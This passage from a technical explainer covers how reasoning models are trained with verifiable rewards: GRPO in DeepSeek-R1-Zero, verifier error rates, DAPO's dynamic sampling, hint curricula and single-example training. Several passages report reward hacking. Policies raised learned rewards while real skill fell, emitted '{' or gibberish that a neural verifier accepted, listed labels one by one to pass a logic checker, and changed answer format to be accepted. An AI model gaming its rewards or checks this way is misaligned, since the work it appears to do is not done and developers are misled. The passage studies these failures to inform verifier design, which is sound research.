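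Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, the format reward matters only while the model is still learning the format. Suppose the format reward is 1 point and all 16 rollouts in a group get it, while 4 of the 16 are also correct. The correct rollouts then get 2 points instead of 1, and the others get 1 instead of 0. The mean also rises by 1, so every advantage stays the same. When only some rollouts in a group use the tags, a wrong answer with tags gets a higher reward than one without, so the model can learn the format from questions it cannot yet solve.

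Neither rule checks the reasoning, so the model could reason in any style, length or language as long as the answer matched.

### The run

| Setting | DeepSeekMath, 2024 | R1-Zero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, after SFT | 671 billion parameters, pretraining only |
| Source of the reward | Learned reward model | Rules |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest rollout, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
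| Weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Updates per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |

Each training step used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. The software generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one policy update per batch. By the last batch, the policy had changed 15 times since it generated the rollouts, so the clipped ratio, which had no effect in the 2024 run, could affect the update.

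Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model used in the KL penalty with the latest policy. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift between replacements but did not limit how far the model could eventually move from its starting point.

The run used 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes, it cost $202,000, not including pretraining the base model.

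On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for American school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The starting accuracy also matters, because if a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success, so nearly every group has a correct answer to reinforce. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

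AIME 2024 took place before the base model's data cutoff in July 2024, so the pretraining text could have contained its problems. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national olympiad is a better check because it took place after the cutoff, so memorised answers can't explain a difference in scores. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built from the same base, scored 43.2%.

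The answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, which DeepSeek describes as the model learning by itself to reflect. But "wait" became common only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the length limit, which it says made both answer length and accuracy jump. GRPO also divides by answer length, which tends to make wrong answers longer, as later experiments on smaller models showed. The accuracy gain is real, but the growth in length is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it seemed in early 2025.

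### What each kind of prompt needs

DeepSeek published a table of its reinforcement-learning prompts. The first four rows are reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, and the last row was used only for the later model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Type | Prompts | What the model has to produce | What scoring it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | The reference answer and rules for matching it |
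| Code | 17,000 | A program or a corrected program | Test cases and a machine to run them |
| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | The correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | The correct option or number |
| General | 66,000 | A helpful reply | A learned reward model |

**Mathematics.** The problems range from school exams to international olympiads. The matching rules have to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer.

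**Code.** The model's program has to pass hidden tests of correctness and speed. For bug fixes, which come from projects on GitHub, the corrected code has to pass the project's unit tests. Such tests can take more work to prepare than an answer key. The data described in the report for R1 include 7,655 competition problems whose official tests are not public. For these, an older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test inputs. The team then used other people's correct submissions to throw out invalid tests, and their incorrect submissions to find the tests that exposed mistakes.

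**Science.** Nearly half of these questions are about chemistry and almost a third are about biology. The multiple-choice format makes answers trivial to check, but it also rewards guessing. Sixteen random guesses on a four-option question will include at least one correct answer 99% of the time. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. If that reasoning had no bearing on the guess, these updates cancel out on average, but they add noise.

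**Logic.** Some logic questions are brain teasers from the web, turned into multiple choice. Others are synthetic and include ciphers, arithmetic puzzles and questions built from programming problems, whose existing test cases supply the answers. Synthetic puzzles are the easiest verifiable prompts to produce, because one program can often generate both the question and its answer.

The general prompts include creative writing, editing and role-play. According to the text, there are also 12,000 questions about harmlessness. Rules can't score the responses to prompts like these, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for them.

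The mathematics set leaves out proofs because DeepSeek found it difficult to determine whether they were correct. A proof has no final answer to match, so a verifier would have to follow the whole argument. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence, and one false step can invalidate a proof. Proof assistants such as Lean can check every step by computer if the model writes its proof in a formal language. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that turned up 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

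### How many questions were there?

DeepSeek states that the 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 epochs, meaning 1.6 passes through the training questions. That doesn't fit the table. At 32 questions per step, the number of distinct questions should be

$$\frac{10{,}400 \times 32}{1.6} = \frac{332{,}800}{1.6} = 208{,}000$$

The four reasoning rows of the table add up to only 80,000 questions. The table gives 17,000 for competition and bug-fixing problems together, but the text lists 17,000 competition problems plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems, so the total might be 88,000. Adding all the general and harmlessness prompts, which R1-Zero did not use, would bring that total to only 166,000. With 80,000 questions, the run would have gone through the data 4.2 times.

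Neither the account of the run nor the description of the data resolves this. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has the same table. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger collection than the one in the table, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Outsiders can't count the questions because DeepSeek did not publish its training data, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) noted.

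An estimate of GRPO's data needs based on R1-Zero should therefore be a range, from about 80,000 to about 208,000 prompts. The 2024 DeepSeekMath run used 144,000, which falls inside that range, so a much larger number of questions does not explain why R1-Zero was so much better.

### The case against neural reward models

DeepSeek gives three reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks: these models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, retraining them takes a lot of computation, and they complicate the training process. The most serious is reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

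In one case the report documents, R1's team trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with DeepSeek-V3 judging which answer in each pair was better. When they trained against this model, the policy learned to produce answers that earned increasingly high rewards, but its performance on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, fell.

DeepSeek limited reward hacking in R1 by using preference rewards for only a few hundred steps. R1 had more training stages than R1-Zero: training on a few thousand demonstrations of readable reasoning, a first round of reinforcement learning, SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. The second round lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general prompts and preference rewards, because DeepSeek found that more steps with these rewards could lead to hacking. Over the whole round, the score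 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while the AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. AlpacaEval is also graded by a language model, so the gain may partly reflect preferences that the grader shares with the reward model.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, because neither rule discouraged this. For R1, DeepSeek added a third rule, a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

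The documented case is only indirect evidence about reasoning tasks, because the reward model that failed was trained to judge helpfulness, and nobody would expect it to judge programs well. A fairer test would compare a rule with a neural verifier that is given the reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a revised version of *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO on mathematics problems. In one run, only a rule-based verifier gave rewards. In others, a small language model rechecked every answer the rule had rejected. At regular intervals, GPT-4o, a much stronger model, judged a sample of the answers to show whether the rewards were still accurate.

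With the rule alone, the model averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks. Adding an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as a second verifier raised this to 57.3%. The team then fine-tuned that small model for verification, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 iterations of training with it, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment dropped steeply. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. This did not happen in the rule-based run.

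This supports DeepSeek, although another neural verifier in the same study, which gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Being a neural network is apparently not enough to make a verifier hackable. But the experiment does show that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to its reliability in training, because training keeps producing new answers and favours whichever ones the verifier accepts.

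Rules are under the same pressure, so a rule can also fail if it tests a stand-in for the goal. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the model should infer a general rule from examples, but the verifier checks only whether the examples end up with the right labels. Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed the labels one by one instead of inferring a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. When researchers trained against such a checker, the reward and the true performance began to diverge at about step 250. A check on the final number is harder to cheat because, for most problems, the only practical way to get the number is to solve the problem.

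### How often rules are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based verifiers on a strong reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. Recall was also lower for stronger models, since they solve problems with more complicated answers, which the matching rules more often fail to recognize. On general science questions with free-form answers, recall dropped below 60%. DeepSeek avoided that problem by making its science questions multiple choice, though this format also rewards correct guesses.

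*TinyV* (2025) traces rejections mainly to natural language in the model's answer or the reference answer. Xin found that verifiers sometimes fail without returning a verdict. One verifier returned a result for only 87.3% of correct rewrites. Those results were all correct, but on the rest it crashed or could not read the expression. The four verifiers in Xin's audit accepted between 0% and 75.1% of boxed answers, depending on whether the software expected a box. A fixed answer format is therefore very important, because the prompt has to tell the model to put its answer where the verifier looks for it.

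Gupta and Joshi report the widely quoted finding from *TinyV* that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. This share of rejections is easy to confuse with the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the verifier rejects 8 of those 80 answers along with all 20 wrong ones, the false-negative rate is 10%, but 8 of the 28 rejections, or 29%, are mistakes.

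Tests for code err in the other direction, by accepting programs that are wrong. The survey collects several measurements:

- The original tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were really wrong.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, a program that searched for loopholes found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. With a single attempt per task, it succeeded on 18.4%.
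- When language models wrote repair tests, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

The SWE-bench figure comes from a deliberate attack, so it measures how many tasks have an exploitable gap, not how often an ordinary model would end up exploiting one. The last figure shows that having a model write more tests, the obvious fix, can replace false positives with false negatives.

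DeepSeek's choice of rule-based rewards still looks right for mathematics. According to the survey, one rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, while a language model acting as verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. By the formula $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, the rule-based checker keeps about 90% of the training signal and the language model about 50%.

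### Which error does more harm

That formula treats the two kinds of error alike: 10% of either leaves 90% of the signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation breaks the symmetry. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that with random errors the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of all rollouts that the verifier accepts. False positives raise $q$ and false negatives lower it, so their effect depends on how hard the question is. This table gives the gap as a percentage of what an error-free verifier would produce:

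| How often the model is right | 10% false negatives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 56% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 56% | 95% |

On a hard question, correct answers are rare, so even a few false positives can outnumber them. If the model is right once in 20 attempts and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, about two in three accepted answers are wrong. On an easy question, wrong answers are rare, so false negatives can outnumber the real mistakes among the rejected answers. False positives probably do more harm overall, because a model has the most left to learn on hard questions.

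In experiments, false positives lowered accuracy more than false negatives did. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and flipped some of the rewards at random. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. Pass@32 fell from 70.1% with clean rewards to 69.3% with false negatives and 67.7% with false positives. Rad and colleagues found the same pattern with far more noise when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. Gupta and Joshi give the results for errors that left only 30% of the signal. Accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards, 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. The theory predicts that noise slows learning without changing the final accuracy, but a real run has a fixed training budget,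 so a model that learns more slowly ends with lower accuracy.

These differences are small, and the errors of an actual rule reduce performance by about as much. Correcting natural false negatives in mathematics added 2.6 points in the *TinyV* experiments and 2.3 in Huang and colleagues' best hybrid run. A model can also learn to avoid false negatives. Gupta and Joshi mention one policy that began to put its answers in a box so that the checker would accept them, and another that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

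The large losses come from false positives that a model can learn to produce. A false negative only withholds a reward, but these false positives reward the model for something easier than solving the problem, such as the "{" in Huang and colleagues' run. Not every gap in a verifier can be exploited. In one experiment from the survey, a model trained on MBPP's tests, which accept some wrong solutions, earned a training reward 8.37 points higher than it should have. Yet its accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps. The gaps were scattered across individual problems, so the model had no single trick to learn.

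## DAPO: choosing problems of the right difficulty

After DeepSeek released R1-Zero, other teams struggled to repeat the result. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, with its training code and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Their first run with ordinary GRPO, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, reached only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model. The finished recipe reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. The team attributed the largest gain to discarding problems on which the model's attempts were all correct or all incorrect.

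### Answers that a program can match

The DAPO team collected problems from the web and competition sites. Many answers were formulas, which matching rules often parse incorrectly, so the team selected or rewrote problems until every answer was a whole number, as in AIME. The verifier then only has to clean up two strings and compare them, according to the project's web page, ByteDance Seed's *DAPO*.

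A language model rewrote the problems. One problem in the paper asks for the smallest $x$ that satisfies $x^2 + y^2 - 22x - 16y + 113 = 0$, and the answer is $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten version states that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, which is 19.

The printed answer is wrong. Completing the square gives $(x-11)^2 + (y-8)^2 = 72$, so the smallest $x$ is $11 - \sqrt{72} = 11 - 6\sqrt{2}$. The sum is still 19 because the mistake only swaps the 2 and the 6, so a rollout that made the same mistake would earn full reward. The new question is also ambiguous, because $11 - 3\sqrt{8}$ is the same number but gives 22, which the verifier would reject. The team calls the rewrites satisfactory "in most cases". Using whole-number answers nearly eliminates errors in reading the answer, but rewriting a question to get one can introduce mistakes.

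### Groups that carry no signal

A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward carries no signal. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $G$ attempts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a zero-signal group is therefore

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the problem | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
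|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When $p$ is very small, the chance of a useful group is about $Gp$, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a problem that the model solves half as often needs about twice as many rollouts for the same chance.

Mixed groups also differ in how much signal they carry. Suppose a share $s$ of the group is correct. Each of the $Gs$ correct rollouts has an advantage of $(1-s)/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, and each of the $G(1-s)$ wrong ones has $-s/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. Ignoring signs, the advantages add up to

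$$Gs \cdot \frac{1-s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}} + G(1-s) \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}} = 2G\sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

For a group of eight, the total is 8.0 with four correct rollouts, 6.9 with two, 5.3 with one and zero with none. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) prove an equivalent identity and use it to bound the size of the update a problem can cause. The bound is highest when half the rollouts are correct. The actual update can be smaller, however, and a large update can still teach the wrong thing.

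GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very hard and nearly solved problems, but not enough to cancel this decline. Without that division, the total would be $2Gs(1-s)$, and a group with one success in eight would have 44% of the maximum instead of 66%.

### Dynamic sampling, step by step

Ordinary GRPO leaves zero-signal groups in the batch, so the number of useful problems per update shrinks as the model improves, and the gradient gets noisier. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces those groups. An example configuration in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the instructions for running DAPO in the open-source library the team used, shows how it works with DAPO's 16 rollouts per problem:

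1. The software draws 1,536 problems and generates 16 rollouts for each, or 24,576 in total.
2. The verifier scores the rollouts, and the software throws out every group that is all correct or all wrong.
3. If fewer than 512 groups remain, the software draws another 1,536 problems and adds their mixed groups. If it still has too few after ten rounds, it stops and tells the user to check the data.
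4. The software keeps 512 groups and discards the rest, including mixed groups it could have used.
5. It computes advantages and trains on the 8,192 rollouts that are left.

At least two-thirds of the rollouts in this configuration are never used in an update. If 40% of the groups are mixed, one round yields about 614 mixed groups, more than the 512 required. If only 30% are mixed, it yields about 461, and the software has to generate another 24,576 rollouts to find the other 51.

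The DAPO team argues that this adds little time, because the few longest answers usually determine how long a batch takes and training needs fewer steps. That depends on the hardware having spare capacity. In Jiang and colleagues' measurements on a small model, generation took at least half the training time, and above a certain batch size, generation time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts.

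Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared DAPO with GRPO at the same total number of rollouts, using DAPO's own problems. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.6% on six mathematics benchmarks with DAPO and 49.0% with GRPO. On three tests of broader reasoning, it averaged 55.9% with DAPO and 51.5% with GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter model also did better on mathematics with GRPO and on broader reasoning with DAPO. Discarding rollouts gives better updates but fewer of them, so dynamic sampling makes most sense when generation takes little compute compared with the rest of training.

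### What each change added

DAPO has other changes besides dynamic sampling. The team added them one after another:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + higher upper limit for clipping | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

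The two changes about length deal with noise in the reward. An answer that runs into the length limit counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO's penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows gradually to a full point at 20,480, so an answer slightly over the threshold loses only a fraction of a point. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 let the probabilities of rare tokens increase more in each update, which helped keep the model's answers varied. In the early GRPO runs, the answers in some groups had become nearly identical, which also makes zero-signal groups more likely.

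The eight-point gain from dynamic sampling is doubtful. Two members of the DAPO team ran reproductions, listed by verl, in which the full recipe scored 52% and the recipe without dynamic sampling scored 50%, a gain of two points. Removing the equal token weights as well lowered the score to 44%, although that run used different hardware and older software. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The team averaged 32 attempts at every problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. The table's rows are also not strictly cumulative, because the best run left out the first change, which ignores cut-off answers.

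### Spending rollouts where they count

Jiang and colleagues avoid most of the waste by choosing during generation which problems get more rollouts. Their method, VIGOR, starts with two rollouts per problem, then gives four more to the half of the problems whose rewards vary most. It halves the set twice more, giving the remaining problems eight more rollouts and then sixteen. A problem kept through every round gets 30 rollouts and one dropped after the first gets two, but the average is still eight. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO needed 2.3 times as many rollouts as VIGOR to reach the target accuracy. The final scores were closer, at 37.9% for VIGOR and 36.6% for GRPO.

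VIGOR's weakness is that very hard problems seldom stand out in the first round. If a problem has a 5% success rate, two attempts produce one right and one wrong answer less than 10% of the time. The method therefore suits problems of medium difficulty better than very hard ones.

Kim and colleagues get a signal from uniform groups by using earlier results. For each problem, the software keeps a running count of successes and failures, both starting at 1, and shrinks the old counts before adding new results. Suppose it halves them each time, and the model gets two of eight right on the first pass and none on the second. The counts become 2.5 and 6.5, then 1.25 and 11.25, so the estimated success rate is 1.25/12.5, or 10%. Against that baseline, each of the eight failures gets an advantage of −0.33 instead of zero, though the model still has no correct answer to learn from on that pass. The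 method raised the average mathematics score over GRPO's by 3.4 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points on the 8-billion-parameter one, with no extra rollouts.

### The useful problems change

The probability $p$ depends on the model as well as the problem, so a dataset that is mostly useful for training one model can be mostly useless for another. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in runs on 64,000 prompts, many never yielded a correct rollout, especially with a weaker model.

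Difficulty also changes during a run. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through GRPO training and estimated each problem's success rate from 32 rollouts. The overall ranking from easy to hard stayed fairly stable, but many problems moved in or out of a given difficulty band. Some became easier and then harder again. If a developer filters the data only once, before training, the selection therefore goes out of date.

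Dynamic sampling checks every problem afresh, which is reliable but takes a lot of compute. GRESO uses less by relying on each problem's history. The more uniform groups a problem has produced in a row, the more likely GRESO is to skip it. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from a small held-out sample of the task the developer cares about. Its method favours problems whose updates improve performance on that sample, because a problem can produce a strong signal and still teach the model nothing useful for the task.

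All these methods need a reference answer for every candidate problem. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose problems without those answers. Wu and colleagues run the model once on each problem and measure how far its internal activations move between the start and end of its reasoning. They then pick problems with large movements that also differ from one another, so people have to write answers only for those. The measure is a stand-in for usefulness, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind it is only a motivation.

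### Problems the model never solves

Filtering does not address the hardest problems. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems. It never solved 147 of them, about 7%. During ordinary GRPO training on the whole set, the share of these 147 that the model could solve within eight attempts rose to about 24% by step 400, then levelled off and was still below 25% after 1,200 steps.

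*POPE* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on hard problems. After long training, the model earned any reward on only 6% of the problems it could not solve at first. Encouraging more varied tokens did not help. Adding easy problems did not fix this either, because what the model learned from them did not help it solve the hard ones.

**More rollouts.** Zero successes in 64 attempts doesn't mean success is impossible. When Zhu and Han gave the untrained model fresh sets of eight attempts, it solved 2.2% of the 147 problems. If all of them were equally hard, that would be a success rate of about 0.28% per attempt, and the model would need about 250 rollouts per problem for an even chance of at least one success. Training time rises sharply well before groups reach that size. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning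 Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports training times for a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,400 hard problems: 5.5 hours with 4 rollouts per problem, 9.9 hours with 8 and 17.5 hours with 16.

**Hints.** A part of a worked solution works much faster. Zhu and Han had DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, write solutions in steps, and put the first steps into the prompt. The share of the 147 problems solved within eight attempts rose steeply:

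| Share of the solution shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved within 8 attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

By the same rough calculation, eight attempts in which the model is given a quarter of the solution are equivalent to about 150 attempts without it. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports a similar effect on hard MATH problems, where showing the model a full solution prefix raised the average reward from 0.091 to 0.790.

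People will use the model without hints. If training treats the hinted prompt as the real task, the model practises finishing solutions that someone else started, and this skill may or may not carry over to solving problems from scratch.

Zhu and Han use a curriculum that withdraws hints separately for each problem. At each visit, the software shows the model a random number of steps, from none up to the problem's current limit. If the model succeeds on at least half its attempts with fewer steps than the limit, that smaller number becomes the new limit. The limit never goes back up. With AdaBack, an existing method that gives more help after failures, the share of visits without hints stayed stuck at about 40%.

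They trained on 128 of the unsolved problems this way and compared the result with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000. The average score over nine benchmarks rose from 36.8% to 47.3% with the hints and to 44.3% with ordinary GRPO. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it rose from 22.9% to 34.0% with the hints and to 31.3% with ordinary GRPO. However, ordinary GRPO scored slightly higher for both models on held-out problems from the same source as the training set.

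This method reduces the number of training problems more than the work involved. Finding the 147 problems took 128,000 attempts, and each training problem needed a worked solution from a stronger model, which ordinary GRPO doesn't need. Zhu and Han dropped the 11 problems that the teacher also failed, which provided some quality control. A problem with a wrong reference answer also looks unsolvable, so a set of never-solved problems is likely to contain a disproportionate number of wrong reference answers.

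*LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (Ding, 2026) uses temporary weights instead of hints in the prompt. When every attempt in a group fails, the software attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and briefly trains only those weights on the worked solutions. The model then tries again with the adapter attached. Any successes replace failures in the group, GRPO updates the original weights, and the software discards the adapter. This produced at least one success in about 43% of the all-wrong groups.

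Over five pairs of runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.8 points higher on average with the adapter than with a DAPO-style recipe without it. That average covers pass@1 to pass@16 on four benchmarks and compares the best scores each method reached during training. Dynamic sampling was off for both methods, so the result doesn't show whether the adapter beats replacing the failed groups with other problems.

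### Medium or hard problems

Researchers disagree about which problems improve a model most, partly because they define "hard" differently. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained several models on the 10% of examples that the base model failed most often. They report gains of up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% from easy examples, and only the models trained on hard examples improved meaningfully on AIME 2025.

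*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, but it defines hard problems differently. On two Qwen mathematics models, medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset. The study counts a problem as hard if the model never solved it in eight attempts. Pikus and colleagues' hard examples kept producing a mix of right and wrong answers throughout training, so many of them would not count as hard here. The results of a second experiment in the study are closer to theirs. It started with problems that the model solved at least once in two attempts, then added those it solved at least once in four and in eight. Adding the harder problems almost always improved the results.

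The peak at one half applies to a single update, which probably explains why somewhat harder problems can be better over a whole run. A problem that starts at a 20% success rate stays useful for longer because it passes through 50% as the model improves, whereas one that starts at 50% soon approaches 100% and is no longer useful.

Li and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with three random seeds. Training only on problems of medium difficulty for the current model reached 64.5% accuracy. Moving up to a somewhat harder band during training raised this to 65.9%, but moving up once more lowered it to 64.1%. These differences are small. The hardest band also came last, so some of the final drop may come from training for longer.

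Training gave better results without unsolved problems, which suggests that they do harm and are not merely wasted. Rare lucky successes are a plausible cause. In one example, a model answered a geometry problem with only the number 40, which was correct, and earned full reward without any reasoning. GRPO strongly reinforces such a guess when it is the only success in its group. Training on Zhu and Han's 128 problems helped even though they were harder still by this measure, but the model had part of a solution to work from.

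## Training on a single problem

The 2024 DeepSeekMath run used about 144,000 questions, DAPO used about 17,000, and Zhu and Han got good results from 128. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used just one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They applied GRPO with a single geometry problem to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH500, a 500-question sample of the MATH benchmark, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, also gave 73.6%. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

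The paper studies another problem in more detail, an algebra question about wind on a sail, which worked about as well. The model trained on it scored 72.8% on MATH500 at the checkpoint with the best overall average, and 74.0% at its best MATH500 checkpoint. A score near 74% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so these runs are effectively tied. The team also picked checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmarks, which probably inflates all the figures slightly.

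### The sail problem

The pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet of sail. How fast is a wind that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet?

The rule is $P = kAV^3$. The first case gives $4 = k \times 2 \times 8^3$, so $k = 1/256$. The second gives $32 = 4V^3/256$, so $V^3 = 2048$ and $V \approx 12.70$. The dataset's reference answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

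The base model could nearly solve this problem already. It usually set up the equation correctly, and its answers varied mainly at the last step, the cube root. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 57.8% of the time and 12.8 6.3% of the time. If the verifier accepts only 12.8, about 40% of groups of eight attempts contain a success to reinforce at the start of training.

To find the problem, the team trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each problem in every pass. They then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied, and the sail problem came first.

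The choice of problem mattered less than this suggests. The team trained on each of 14 problems separately, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points, including the problem ranked last. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong reference answer, which raised the score by 18 points, and one that was too hard, which raised it by 9. The model almost never earned a reward on either.

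The problem's topic mattered little. Training on one of the number theory problems gave 66.1% on number theory questions, while training on a precalculus problem gave 82.3% on the same questions. The steps needed to solve the problem seem to matter more. Training on just the hardest step of the sail problem, "Calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$", gave an average of 30.0% over the six benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for the full problem.

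### One prompt, 1.4 million rollouts

Using a single prompt did not make training cheaper. The software copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy:

$$128 \times 8 = 1{,}024 \text{ rollouts per step}, \qquad 1{,}024 \times 1{,}400 \approx 1.43 \text{ million rollouts}$$

The model trained for about 1,400 steps before it began to overfit the sail problem. By then it had generated more than a quarter as many rollouts for that one problem as DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated in its entire run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't save computation and may need more.

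Generating rollouts is also the slowest part of training. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that generating a batch of rollouts took 320 seconds, while computing the gradient took 36.

The run on the larger dataset also repeated its problems many times. It reached its best MATH500 score at step 1,160, after going through the 1,209 problems about 123 times at 128 problems per step. The experiment therefore compares one problem repeated about 180,000 times with 1,209 problems repeated about 120 times each. Neither run shows what happens when a model sees every problem only once or twice.

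### Why test accuracy kept rising

The model was already solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its average on the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When the model was trained on the geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

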